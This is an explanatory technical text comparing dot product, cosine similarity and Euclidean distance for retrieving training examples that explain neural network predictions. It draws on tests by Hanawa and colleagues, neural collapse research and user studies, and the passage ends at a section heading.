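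### Scores that read the labels

The class test compares the training label with the predicted label, and Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos can use both labels directly through the loss. A score that compares hidden layers uses only the representations, so the same high success rate is less impressive for Grad-Cos than for a hidden-layer score.

In the extreme case, a score could be 1 for every training example with the predicted label and 0 for all the others. It would pass the class test for every query but give no basis for choosing which cat photo to show. Any score, even the dot product with its hubs, also passes if the software searches only among training examples of the predicted class. Filtering this way is reasonable in practice, but a developer who does it can't use the class test to choose between scores.

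The subclass test largely answers this objection, since the merged labels don't identify the original class. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that the part of Grad-Cos that depends on prediction errors and labels performed at about chance level in the subclass test when used alone. The class test is still useful for finding bad scores, because a score that can use the labels but retrieves examples from the wrong class has a serious defect.

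Requiring the same class can also hide useful information. If the closest training example to a photo labelled "cat" is a dog, the photo may lie near the boundary between the classes, which would help a user decide whether to trust the prediction. Doyle and colleagues argued in 2004 that cases near a boundary can explain more than the closest case.

### Whether a network keeps merged classes apart

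Training on merged labels doesn't directly teach a network to distinguish the original classes. If the network represents cats and frogs alike, a frog is a faithful explanation for a cat, but the subclass test counts it as a failure. Hanawa and colleagues accept that the test would be unsuitable for such a network. To show that their networks did distinguish the original classes, they plotted the all-layer representations in two dimensions. The original classes formed fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC, but clusters with only vague boundaries for CIFAR10 and AGNews.

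These plots are weak evidence. The all-layer representation includes early layers, which may stay close to the input, so clusters could appear there even if the last hidden layer no longer separated the classes. A plot for an untrained network would have helped separate the effect of training from the structure of the data. For CIFAR10, Hanawa and colleagues don't specify whether the pre-training used merged labels. If it used the original ten, it would have trained the networks to separate the classes.

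Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) later provided better evidence in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*. They merged the ten CIFAR10 classes into five nearly arbitrary pairs, such as cat with ship and airplane with dog, and trained a larger network, ResNet-18, until it fitted the merged labels perfectly. The last-hidden-layer vectors of each pair formed what looked like a single tight cluster, but the two original classes remained separate groups within it, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues recovered these groups without using the original labels and trained a simple classifier on them. It identified the original class of more than 93% of test photos, about as many as the same network gets right after normal training.

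So networks do retain the original classes, at least in this case, and the information needed to pass the subclass test is present. But the differences within a merged class are small compared with those between merged classes, and the prediction doesn't need them. A score can therefore pass by detecting a distinction that the network kept but may not have used.

### Studies with users

Hanawa and colleagues didn't test their explanations on people. They argue from algorithm aversion, the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Users who see a dog offered as the reason for "cat" would presumably take the prediction for a mistake too, even if it is correct. This is plausible, but it doesn't address wrong predictions, which users should doubt. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*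 (2025), a review, reports that example-based explanations were persuasive in user studies and often made people rely on incorrect predictions. The identical class test can't detect this danger, because when a prediction is wrong, the test requires an example that supports the error.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested whether similar examples help people notice a network's errors. The 98 participants, all native English speakers, each saw 36 digits written in Kannada, an Indian script. The network had misclassified half of the digits, and participants rated whether each prediction was correct. Three training examples appeared beside each digit. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, chosen using the network's activations and output weights. The other saw examples chosen for their closeness to a typical member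 of the predicted class, with extra weight on the image regions that matter most for that class.

| Measure | Ordinary neighbours | Class-typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Rating of wrong predictions as correct (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right predictions as correct (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The class-typical examples helped people more, even though they were farther from the query, with an average Euclidean distance of 6.87 against 4.92. Ford and Keane argue that a typical example makes it obvious when the query doesn't belong to the predicted class, while a close neighbour may share the unusual features that misled the network. The gain was modest, and the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how helpful they found the explanations. No group saw predictions without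 examples, so we can't tell how much either kind helps compared with the prediction alone.

Both methods drew examples only from the predicted class, so both would score 100% on the identical class test, and the test can't detect the difference between the groups. The formula for the class-typical method doesn't contain the query, so as written it selects the same three examples for every digit with the same predicted class, which makes those examples hubs by design. Repetition seems to do little harm when the repeated examples are typical of the class, unlike the odd examples that the dot product tends to repeat.

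It is less clear whether an example has to be real. *Comparables XAI* (2026) reports that participants were willing to consider hypothetical examples close to the query instead of real ones farther away, though with somewhat less trust. It also notes that most user research on example-based explanations has focused on their intuitive appeal.

Some recent work uses AI models in place of human participants. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) compares a new search method with Euclidean distance and cosine similarity on four image datasets. GPT-4o and Gemini, as judges, preferred the new method's neighbours in 76.5% to 97% of cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) includes a prompt telling a model to pretend to be a participant in a study of reliance on AI. The model receives a prediction about a person in census data and the two nearest training examples,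 each with its true label and the label the AI predicted. AI judges are cheap and may approximate human opinions of similarity, but they can't show how people's trust changes.

None of these user studies compared the dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as ways to choose explanations. The closest human evidence comes from a task in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. A network can do the same task by finding the most similar pair and rejecting the third object. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that networks generally matched people's choices better with cosine similarity than with the dot product. This supports cosine similarity as a measure of what people find alike, but the participants were not judging a prediction, and the comparison did not include Euclidean distance.

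## Comparing raw inputs

Raw inputs are the simplest vectors to compare, because the comparison needs no network. For an image, the vector lists the pixel values, so a CIFAR10 photo of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours becomes 3,072 numbers. For a text, each coordinate is usually the number of times one vocabulary word occurs. For a row of a table, each column supplies one coordinate. All three scores match coordinates by position, which makes sense only if each coordinate means the same thing in every example.

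### Pixels

Pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 255 for white. Since none are negative, an entirely white image has the largest possible dot product with any query. Bright photos have a similar but smaller advantage. If the software first subtracts the average image, some values become negative, and the dot product favours high-contrast photos instead.

Euclidean distance favours images with little contrast. Suppose a query and a training photo have the same average brightness, the same standard deviation σ of pixel values, and a correlation of ρ between their pixels. Their mean squared difference per pixel is 2σ²(1 − ρ). For the query and a flat grey image of the same brightness, it is only σ², so the grey image is closer than the training photo unless ρ is above 0.5, which is probably rare for photos of two different cats.

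*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) generated about a million pictures with image generators trained on CIFAR10 and searched them for near-copies of training photos. Even with a very strict limit on pixel distance, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes.

Cosine similarity stays the same if a change in brightness multiplies every pixel by the same number, but not if it adds the same number to every pixel. The four-pixel images (10, 20, 10, 20) and (20, 10, 20, 10) have opposite patterns and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Adding 100 to every pixel of both raises it to 0.996. *Monge's Optimal Transport Distance for Image Classification* (2016) also tries Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting each image's own mean. Neither kind of brightness change affects Pearson correlation, which is −1 for this pair before and after the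 addition.

Adjusting brightness cannot correct misalignment. If a row of eight pixels is black (0) except for one white pixel (1), moving the white pixel one place to the right produces a row at a squared distance of 2 from the original, and the dot product and cosine similarity of the two rows are both 0. An entirely black row is closer to the original, at a squared distance of 1. If the original instead has w adjacent white pixels, the shifted copy is still at a squared distance of 2, but the black row is at a squared distance of w, and the cosine similarity between the original and the copy is (w − 1)/w. After a small shift, broad shapes therefore still match, but fine detail such as fur does not.

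Stanford course slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (2026), show a photo beside three altered copies: one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original in pixel distance, but people don't notice such shifts, according to a viewer study in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022). A shift also changes an image's distance to other images (*Not just a matter of semantics*, 2018), so a shifted query may retrieve different training examples.

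Networks can be sensitive to shifts too. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* cites a finding by Azulay and Weiss that moving an image by one pixel changed a classifier's prediction for 30% of 1,000 images. But pixel distance can't identify those images, because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Word counts

Pasting a text twice into one document doubles every word count. The doubled document has twice the original's dot product with any query, although it contains nothing new. Its Euclidean distance from the original is the same as an empty document's. Its cosine similarity to the original is 1. The Stanford NLP Group describes cosine similarity as the standard way to compensate for document length. According to lecture slides from the University of North Carolina, long documents are also more likely to contain a query's words, and the dot product does not correct for this.

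Hanawa and colleagues show which AGNews headlines each score retrieved for four queries.

| Query | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerry's lead in a California poll | "in brief" | A poll on Bush and Kerry | The same poll |
| People not eligible for Google's share sale | Insiders getting rich from the sale | The same story | A tribute to Smoky Smith, a war hero |
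| IBM hiring more workers | "athletes to watch" | Volkswagen workers' stoppages | The Smoky Smith tribute |
| Tougher rules and the "law's game" | Profiting from Moore's law | The same story | The Smoky Smith tribute |

Counting the words and punctuation marks in the headlines reproduces the first row. "In brief" shares only the word "in" with the Kerry query, but it is so short that its squared distance from the query is 11. The other poll story has a much higher dot product with the query, 7 against 1, but its extra words raise its squared distance to 13. Cosine similarity corrects for length and gives 0.53 for the poll story and 0.21 for "In brief".

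The poll story is a sensible result, but four of the seven points in its dot product come from the news agency's tag, "(reuters)". Word counts also have a form of misalignment. The words "doctor" and "physician" are separate coordinates, so a match between them adds nothing to any of the scores.

The Smoky Smith headline is long, and eight of its words were outside the model's vocabulary. Software usually replaces all such words with one placeholder. If the placeholder has a single coordinate, the headline's value on that coordinate is 8. The Google query contains one unknown word, so its dot product with the headline is 9, with 8 from the placeholder and 1 from the word "to". The story about insiders scores only 5, although it mentions Google's share sale, as the query does. All three queries that retrieved the Smoky Smith headline contain an unknown word, and the Kerry query does not. So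 the headline is a hub for queries with unknown words, whatever their subject.

### Table columns

In a table, the units affect how much each column counts toward the distance. An exercise on Dodona, a platform for programming courses, gives the example of salary and age. A salary difference of $1,000 adds 1,000,000 to the squared distance, while an age difference of 50 years adds 2,500, so age has almost no effect on the search. If the table gave ages in minutes, the 50-year difference would be about 26 million and age would dominate instead.

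The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Turcotte (2025), in *Scaling*, gives an example with three houses:

| House | Rooms | Square feet |
|---|---|---|
| a (query) | 4 | 1,500 |
| b | 8 | 1,520 |
| c | 4 | 1,300 |

In the original units, house b is about 20 from house a, and house c is 200 away. After standardisation, the distances are 2.13 and 2.01, so c is the nearest. The dot product is higher for b in the original units because b has the larger floor area, but it is higher for c after standardisation. Cosine similarity is higher for c in both cases, but in the original units both b and c score above 0.99999 because floor area almost entirely determines the direction of every vector.

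Standardising stops a column's units from determining its weight, but it gives every column the same weight, even one that has nothing to do with the prediction. These new weights don't come from the model either.

### Where raw inputs pass the class test

The table shows the success rates that Hanawa and colleagues report for the identical class test. The text models are Bi-LSTMs, networks that process a sentence word by word in both directions.

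| Dataset and model | Classes | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 10 | 93% | 94% | 69% |
| Segment, three-layer network | 7 | 93% | 91% | 37% |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 6 | 70% | 73% | 33% |
| Vehicle, three-layer network | 4 | 65% | 66% | 25% |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 4 | 39% | 47% | 28% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional network | 10 | 26% | 29% | 10% |
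| Reported average, all models | | 61.5% | 66.9% | 33.6% |

Cosine similarity's advantage over Euclidean distance is probably smaller than it appears from the averages, because its thirteen separate rates average 63.4%, not 66.9%. The dot product is clearly the worst, and on CIFAR10 it does no better than chance.

Raw inputs work for MNIST because the digits are scaled to a common size and centred. A pixel in the middle is usually white in an 8 and black in a 0, and the strokes are thick enough to overlap despite small differences in handwriting. Segment's inputs are also comparable because each column holds the same measurement for every example.

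In CIFAR10, the same pixel may show an animal's ear in one photo and the sky in another, and the background often fills more of the photo than the object does. Course notes from Seoul National University's *First Approaches for Image Classification* include a horse's head whose nearest training photo is a red car, presumably because both have a black background. They also report that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest photo by Euclidean distance is right 35.4% of the time, even when it searches all 50,000 training photos. Hanawa and colleagues searched 5,000, so using ten times as many photos seems to help only modestly.

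The gap between the datasets is wider in the stricter top-ten test. All ten examples had the right class for 63% of MNIST queries with Euclidean distance and 67% with cosine similarity, but for practically no CIFAR10 queries with any score. In the identical subclass test, the averages were 64.4% for Euclidean distance, 62.1% for cosine similarity and 34.6% for the dot product.

On Vehicle, the dot product passed the top-ten test for 15% of queries, compared with 10% for cosine similarity and 9% for Euclidean distance, even though it did far worse than both on the ordinary test. This is probably because ten or so rows with large values acted as hubs, and a query passes whenever they all share its predicted class. Standardising the columns would affect this result, but Hanawa and colleagues don't report whether they did so.

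### The same ranking for every model

The retrieved examples can't explain a prediction, even when they look right, as they do for digits, because the search never uses the model. This is why all three scores have a correlation of exactly 1 in the model randomization test. Suppose one classifier labels the horse's head "horse" and another labels it "car". A pixel search returns the red car for both, and the car would look like a convincing reason for the second prediction.

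For raw inputs, the identical class test measures how often the model's prediction matches the label of the nearest training example. With Euclidean distance on MNIST, the success rate was 93% for the convolutional network but 88% for logistic regression, although the search was the same. Logistic regression makes more mistakes, so its predictions match the neighbours' labels less often. The high rates show that similar digits tend to have the same label, which is a property of the data.

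Changing a column's units can also change a raw-input ranking without changing the predictions. If we convert a column of lengths from metres to millimetres and divide the model's weights for that column by 1,000, every prediction stays the same. But the column now adds a million times as much to squared distances, so the search may return different training examples.

Inputs that are very close together must receive similar predictions, so a very small raw distance does give some information about the model. In logistic regression, for example, the difference between two inputs' scores for a class is at most the Euclidean distance between the inputs times the norm of that class's weights. But two different photos of cats are usually so far apart in pixels that this limit hardly constrains their scores. The main exception is a k-nearest-neighbours classifier that makes its predictions by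 comparing raw inputs.

### Baselines and near-duplicates

Hanawa and colleagues include raw inputs only as "naive baselines", which is a good use for them. A score that uses the model should retrieve better examples than a pixel search, or at least equally good ones that depend on the model. Researchers also use pixel baselines when they trace generated images back to training photos. The baseline also shows which datasets are too easy. Pixels already pass for 94% of MNIST queries, so even a score that passes for 99% can show only a small improvement.

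Raw inputs are also useful for finding near-duplicates, where small differences matter. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* measures pixel distance on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports that saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by only about 0.02. A picture of blue sky can be close to many training photos without being a copy, so the researchers compared each generated image's distance to its nearest training photo with its average distance to the 50 nearest. One sky image was 0.06 from its nearest photo but about as close to many others, so it didn't count as a copy. An image that did count was 0.07 from its nearest photo, while almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. The researchers found copies of 1,280 training photos this way.

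Pixel searches still miss copies that have been cropped, shifted or recoloured. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) therefore used a network's representations to search for duplicates in CIFAR10, then checked the pairs by eye using a pixel-by-pixel difference image. They found 286 test photos with a duplicate in the training set, though none of the duplicates was an exact copy.

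Recent work on medical images has similar limits. *DIPBox* (2026) describes a Euclidean filter followed by a manual check, partly to exclude nearly blank images. *Dataset Collections* (2026) uses perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints of an image's appearance, to find duplicate scans. In a manual check of 5,000 pairs, all pairs with identical hashes were duplicates, but the method missed many duplicates that had been cropped or processed differently.

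A near-duplicate is worth showing to a user because the model may have memorised it. Barz and Denzler tested a network that misclassified 5.3% of all CIFAR10 test photos but none of those with a duplicate in the training set.

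## Comparing hidden-layer representations

A ranking based on hidden-layer activations can depend on the model, unlike that of a pixel search. Hanawa and colleagues tested all three scores on the last hidden layer and on the all-layer representation, using the seven small networks in their 2020 study that have hidden layers. They report these average success rates:

| Score | Class test, last hidden layer | Subclass test, last hidden layer | Class test, all layers | Subclass test, all layers |
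|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 88.0% | 63.1% | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Cosine similarity | 88.8% | 63.6% | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product | 57.9% | 28.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |

Cosine similarity between raw inputs averages 61% on the class test and 64% on the subclass test for the same seven networks. The last hidden layer therefore adds about 27 percentage points on the class test and nothing on the subclass test.

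### How training groups examples by class

The output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. Weighted sums can only produce flat boundaries between classes, so the earlier layers have to move the classes apart. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so training continues to separate the classes even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

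Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured where this process leads. They trained three types of image network on seven datasets, in most cases for 350 passes through the data, well past the point where the training error reached zero. They called the outcome neural collapse, and it has four parts:

- The last-hidden-layer vectors of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
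- After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means have equal norms and the angles between them are equal and as wide as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). With ten classes, it is −0.11, an angle of about 96°.
- The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its centred mean.
- The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest by Euclidean distance.

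Complete collapse would make the class test easy, but it would give all the cats and frogs in a merged class the same vector. They would then tie under every score, so the software would have to pick one arbitrarily and could pass the subclass test only by chance.

The equal-norm result holds only after centring, which matters for the dot product. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses small networks whose hidden units replace negative values with zero. Under strong assumptions about the data, the vectors of each class converge to one direction, at right angles to those of other classes, but can keep different lengths. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) also finds right angles between classes, in a simplified model that treats the representations as free variables.

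In this arrangement, all three scores find the right class. Examples from other classes have a dot product of zero with the query, and those from its own class have a positive one. But the dot product always ranks the longest vector in the class first, so it retrieves the same example, a hub, for every query in that class. Cosine similarity scores all examples in the class equally, and Euclidean distance ranks first the example whose length is closest to the query's.

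Many networks never reach this state. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT-Base, a language model, on two datasets each, and found no strong evidence of collapse even after more than three times the usual length of training. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that variation within classes exceeded variation between classes in most of the networks it tested. The signs of the units' values were still enough to recover the classes, so class retrieval needs much less than full collapse.

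Neural collapse may not extend to the query, which is normally a test input, because training acts directly only on training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 did not show the same collapse on test photos. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2021 study by Galanti and others reached the opposite conclusion. If test inputs don't collapse, a query can lie well away from a tight cluster of training examples, and small differences among those examples determine which one the user sees.

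### What determines the order within a class

These small differences affect the three scores in different ways. Let μ be the mean of a class, μ + e the vector of one of its training examples, and μ + d the vector of the query. Without the terms that are the same for every training example in the class, the rankings depend on:

- dot product: μ·e + d·e
- Euclidean distance: d·e − ½‖e‖²
- cosine similarity, when e is small compared with μ: approximately d·e′, where e′ is the part of e at right angles to μ

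The term d·e is large when the query and the training example differ from the class mean in the same way, as two cats might in a merged class of cats and frogs. The dot product also includes μ·e, which doesn't depend on the query, so it raises the scores of the same training examples for every query in the class. Because μ is usually much longer than d, this term can outweigh the useful term, d·e.

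For example, suppose the class mean is (10, 0) and the query, a cat, is at (10, 1). One training cat is also at (10, 1), and a training frog is at (10.5, −1). The dot product ranks the frog higher, by 104 to 101. Cosine similarity ranks the cat higher, by 1.00 to 0.98, and so does Euclidean distance, with squared distances of 0 for the cat and 4.25 for the frog.

The subclass results fit this analysis. On the three image networks, the dot product between last hidden layers passes the subclass test for 20% to 24% of queries, hardly better than picking a random example from the right merged class.

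Headlines from AGNews illustrate the loss of detail:

| Query and predicted class | Score | Top example, last hidden layer | Top example, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerry's lead in a California poll (World) | Cosine similarity | A hurricane nearing Florida (Sci/Tech) | The same hurricane story |
| | Dot product | Eurozone ministers discussing oil prices (World) | Business cash for Bush, lawyers for Kerry (World) |
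| People not eligible for Google's share sale (Sci/Tech) | Cosine similarity | A breakthrough in hydrogen fuel (Sci/Tech) | Insiders getting rich from the sale (Sci/Tech) |
| | Dot product | An earnings warning from Novell (Sci/Tech) | Siemens backing wireless technology (Sci/Tech) |

The hydrogen fuel story has the same label as the Google story but little else in common with it. This retrieval passes the class test and may accurately reflect how the network represents the two headlines, but few readers would accept it as an explanation. The hurricane story fails the class test. Like the query, it ends with the news agency's tag "(reuters)". This network classifies a headline from its last state, so the shared ending may account for the match.

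### Which differences survive

Networks can still keep finer distinctions at the last hidden layer. Yang and colleagues used a trained classifier to tell the original CIFAR10 classes apart at that layer. For MobileNetV2, however, cosine similarity finds the right original class for only 32% of queries.

Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. Yang and colleagues merged two classes at a time, while Hanawa and colleagues merged the ten classes into two groups. The methods also differ. A trained classifier can give a large weight to a small difference between cats and ships, but a nearest-neighbour search counts each difference at its actual size, so unrelated variation may obscure it. Architecture and training settings also matter. Yang and colleagues found the finer groups in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and the strength of these groups varied with the learning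 rate and the penalty on large weights.

How well the original classes can still be told apart also depends on how different the merged classes are. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official categories of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five related classes. Within one vehicle category, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When they merged classes at random instead, the original classes were much easier to tell apart. The subclass test also merges classes at random, so its success rates may be too optimistic for real categories, whose members resemble one another. However, because crabs and lobsters are similar, a training image of a lobster is a fairly acceptable explanation for a prediction about a crab.

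Training time has a similar effect. In the merged-class experiment, groups based on the original classes appeared early, and the training labels influenced the grouping more strongly later. Yang and colleagues also randomly split each CIFAR10 class into two labels. The network first formed ten groups and then moved towards twenty, although nothing in the photos distinguished the two halves of a class. A search using representations from late in training would therefore tend to separate photos just because their labels differ. Stopping training earlier might give more natural neighbours, but they would explain the predictions of a different network.

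### Why the dot product works on some networks

The average of 57.9% for the dot product hides a split between networks. The table shows class-test results for the last hidden layer.

| Network and dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR10 | 10 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bi-LSTM, TREC | 6 | 86% | 93% | 89% | 89% |
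| Bi-LSTM, AGNews | 4 | 80% | 89% | 85% | 84% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10 | 98% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Three-layer network, Vehicle | 4 | 77% | 26% | 74% | 72% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR10 | 10 | 72% | 20% | 78% | 75% |
| Three-layer network, Segment | 7 | 98% | 17% | 97% | 97% |

Hanawa and colleagues attribute failures of the dot product to training examples with long vectors, but they don't explain why some networks avoid the problem. The explanations below are inferences from the architectures and the published results.

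The networks' accuracy can't explain why the dot product works well on some of them and poorly on others. The dot product is close to chance on the Segment network, which classifies 98% of test inputs correctly, but does well on the AGNews network, which is right only 80% of the time.

Bounded activations are a more promising explanation. A Bi-LSTM computes each value of its state by multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by a number between −1 and 1, so no value can exceed 1 in size. These networks have 16 units in each direction, so if the last layer joins both directions, no vector can be longer than √32, or about 5.7. The standard MobileNetV2 also caps its activations, at 6. A cap prevents a few extremely long vectors from dominating every search, though it still allows very short ones. It would also make lengths more equal if training pushes many values close to the limit.

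The number and sign of the coordinates probably matter as well. The convolutional network's last hidden layer has 16 coordinates. If none are negative, ten classes can be at right angles to one another only if each class uses its own one or two coordinates. More likely, the classes share coordinates and the angles between them are small. At a cosine of 0.8, a vector from the wrong class has a higher dot product than a perfectly aligned one if it is more than 25% longer. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 coordinates in this layer, so its classes can more easily use separate ones. A Bi-LSTM's coordinates can be negative, so its classes can point in opposite directions.

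On Vehicle, the vector lengths probably come from the data. The dot-product rankings from the trained and random networks have an average correlation of 0.85 for the last hidden layer and 0.97 for all layers. For cosine similarity, which ignores length, the correlations are −0.09 and −0.01. In a network that only takes weighted sums and replaces negative values with zero, doubling the input doubles every activation, apart from the effect of constant terms. A table row with large values would therefore have a long vector in almost any such network, trained or not, and the dot product would keep retrieving it.

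A developer could test these explanations by plotting the norms of the training vectors and then subtracting the mean vector before the search. If the problem is a direction shared by all the classes, subtracting the mean should raise the dot product's success rate. Hanawa and colleagues don't report such a test for the last hidden layer.

Bounded values explain why the dot product performs as well as cosine similarity on the text networks, but not why it performs better. A plausible reason is that long vectors belong to training examples that the network classifies confidently. These examples are more likely to have the expected label than examples near a decision boundary, which can still have a high cosine similarity. The stricter top-ten test supports this explanation, with the dot product passing for 64% of AGNews queries and 75% of TREC queries, compared with 51% and 69% for cosine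 similarity.

The advantage disappears in the subclass test, which requires finer similarity. On TREC, the dot product passes this test for 40% of queries and cosine similarity for 75%. The pattern is clearer on MobileNetV2, where the dot product passes the class test for every query but the subclass test for only 22%. On these networks, the dot product seems to retrieve typical members of the class regardless of the query.

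### Joining every hidden layer

The all-layer representation places the activations of every hidden layer in one vector. If q_l and b_l are the parts of the query's and the training example's vectors that come from layer l, then

‖q − b‖² = Σ_l ‖q_l − b_l‖²

q·b = Σ_l q_l·b_l

When the layers' activations are concatenated into vectors q and b, the dot product and the squared Euclidean distance are each the sum of the separate layers' values. Cosine similarity is a weighted sum of the layers' cosine similarities, with weight ‖q_l‖ ‖b_l‖ / (‖q‖ ‖b‖) for layer l. A layer therefore counts for more if it has more activations or larger ones. Making a layer's activations ten times as large makes its contribution to the squared distance a hundred times as large.

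In image networks, joining the outputs of all hidden layers gives early layers most of the weight. The convolutional network for MNIST has six layers of 16 channels and shrinks the image after every two layers. If the convolutions themselves preserve the image size, which Hanawa and colleagues don't specify, the first two layers contain 76% of the joined numbers and the last hidden layer contains 0.05%. These proportions follow from how convolutional networks process images and weren't chosen for explanation.

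Early layers still help with subclasses, because training has less reason to erase differences there. The table compares subclass success rates for cosine similarity.

| Network and dataset | Raw input | Last hidden layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR10 | 29% | 32% | 71% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR10 | 31% | 33% | 50% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 95% | 89% | 98% |
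| Bi-LSTM, TREC | 82% | 75% | 77% |
| Bi-LSTM, AGNews | 49% | 54% | 59% |
| Three-layer network, Vehicle | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| Three-layer network, Segment | 92% | 93% | 94% |

Most of the average gain comes from the three image networks. MobileNetV2's result is the most interesting because neither raw pixels nor the last hidden layer gets much above 30%, so the layers in between must contain subclass information that is hard to find in the pixels and is mostly lost by the last layer. However, some of this information may come from pre-training, if the pre-training used the original labels.

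On the other datasets, joining layers helps little or not at all. For TREC, even comparing raw word counts works better. The recovered detail is also seldom enough to get every example in a longer list right. With MobileNetV2, all of the top ten examples have the right subclass for only 16% of queries.

Joining layers slightly weakens class retrieval. The class-test rate for cosine similarity falls from 78% to 71% on the CIFAR10 convolutional network. On MobileNetV2 it falls only from 100% to 97%, but the share of queries with ten correct examples drops from 98% to 84%.

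Cosine similarity also does better than Euclidean distance on the joined vectors, by 71% to 49% in the MobileNetV2 subclass test. Early image layers respond more strongly to photos with high contrast, so Euclidean distance may favour low-contrast photos there, as it does with pixels.

### What a random network preserves

The joined representation fails the model randomization test with all three scores, partly because of its results on MNIST. Its correlations there are 0.78 for cosine similarity, 0.79 for Euclidean distance and 0.80 for the dot product, compared with 0.24, 0.15 and 0.39 for the last hidden layer of the same network.

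The correlations can be this high because random layers preserve many of the similarities between inputs. Suppose a unit has a random weight vector w, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For two inputs x and y, the expected value of (w·x)(w·y) is x·y. In a wide layer of such units, the dot product of the two representations sums (w·x)(w·y) over many random weight vectors, so it is nearly proportional to x·y.

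If the units replace negative values with zero and the weights are normally distributed, the expected product becomes

‖x‖ ‖y‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

where θ is the angle between x and y. This falls steadily as the angle grows, so for inputs of equal length, pairs that were more similar before the layer are still more similar after it. The layer does compress the differences. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0 before the layer and about 0.32 after it. With each further layer the differences shrink, and random errors from the limited number of units have more effect on the order. Early layers should therefore preserve the input ranking best, and they dominate the joined vector.

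This explains the correlation only if the trained network also preserves the input ranking. It apparently does on MNIST, because the joined layers pass the subclass test only slightly more often than raw pixels do. The CIFAR10 convolutional network has the same architecture, but its correlation for cosine similarity is only 0.09. Training may have changed its layers more, or its random version may keep less of the pixel ranking. Comparing each network's ranking with the pixel ranking would show which.

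Hanawa and colleagues reject the joined representation because it fails on some datasets. This is sensible if one score must work for every model, but too strict for a single known network. With MobileNetV2, the correlation for cosine similarity is only 0.02, and the subclass results are far better than at the last hidden layer. On Segment and MNIST, however, users may get little more than a search over the inputs.

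### Searching one layer at a time

Layers don't have to share a vector to contribute to an explanation. A developer could scale each layer's vector to the same norm before joining them, which would give every layer equal weight in the cosine similarity. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoid joining altogether:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training examples with the highest cosine similarity to the query.
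2. Count how many neighbours, over all the layers, have a label that differs from a candidate class.
3. Compare this count with the counts for a separate set of labelled examples that the network did not train on.
4. Predict the class whose count is the least unusual, and report how well the neighbours support it.

Each layer has the same number of votes, whether it contains 100 numbers or 10,000. The resulting classifier was about as accurate as the original network, with accuracies of 99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% on photos of house numbers and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs.

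Searching each layer separately also shows where the neighbours change. In the traffic-sign network, neighbours had many different labels in the early layers and fewer in the later ones. Papernot and McDaniel also tested images altered slightly to deceive the network. In the early layers, the neighbours of such an image often still had the correct label, although the network's final answer was wrong. With one type of alteration, the MNIST network was right 0.7% of the time and the neighbour vote 94.4%. With another, the vote was right only 16.8% of the time. A joined vector gives a single ranking, which doesn't show these disagreements between layers.

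The drawback is that there is no longer one obvious example to show. For their visual explanations, Papernot and McDaniel used only the last hidden layer and searched only within the predicted class. An ImageNet classifier labelled a photo of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training photos showed basketball players with a ball that looked similar and was often in the same place. When they cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became tennis players on green backgrounds.

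The cropping tested whether the ball mattered, but not whether the basketball photos caused the first prediction.

### Class scores as dot products

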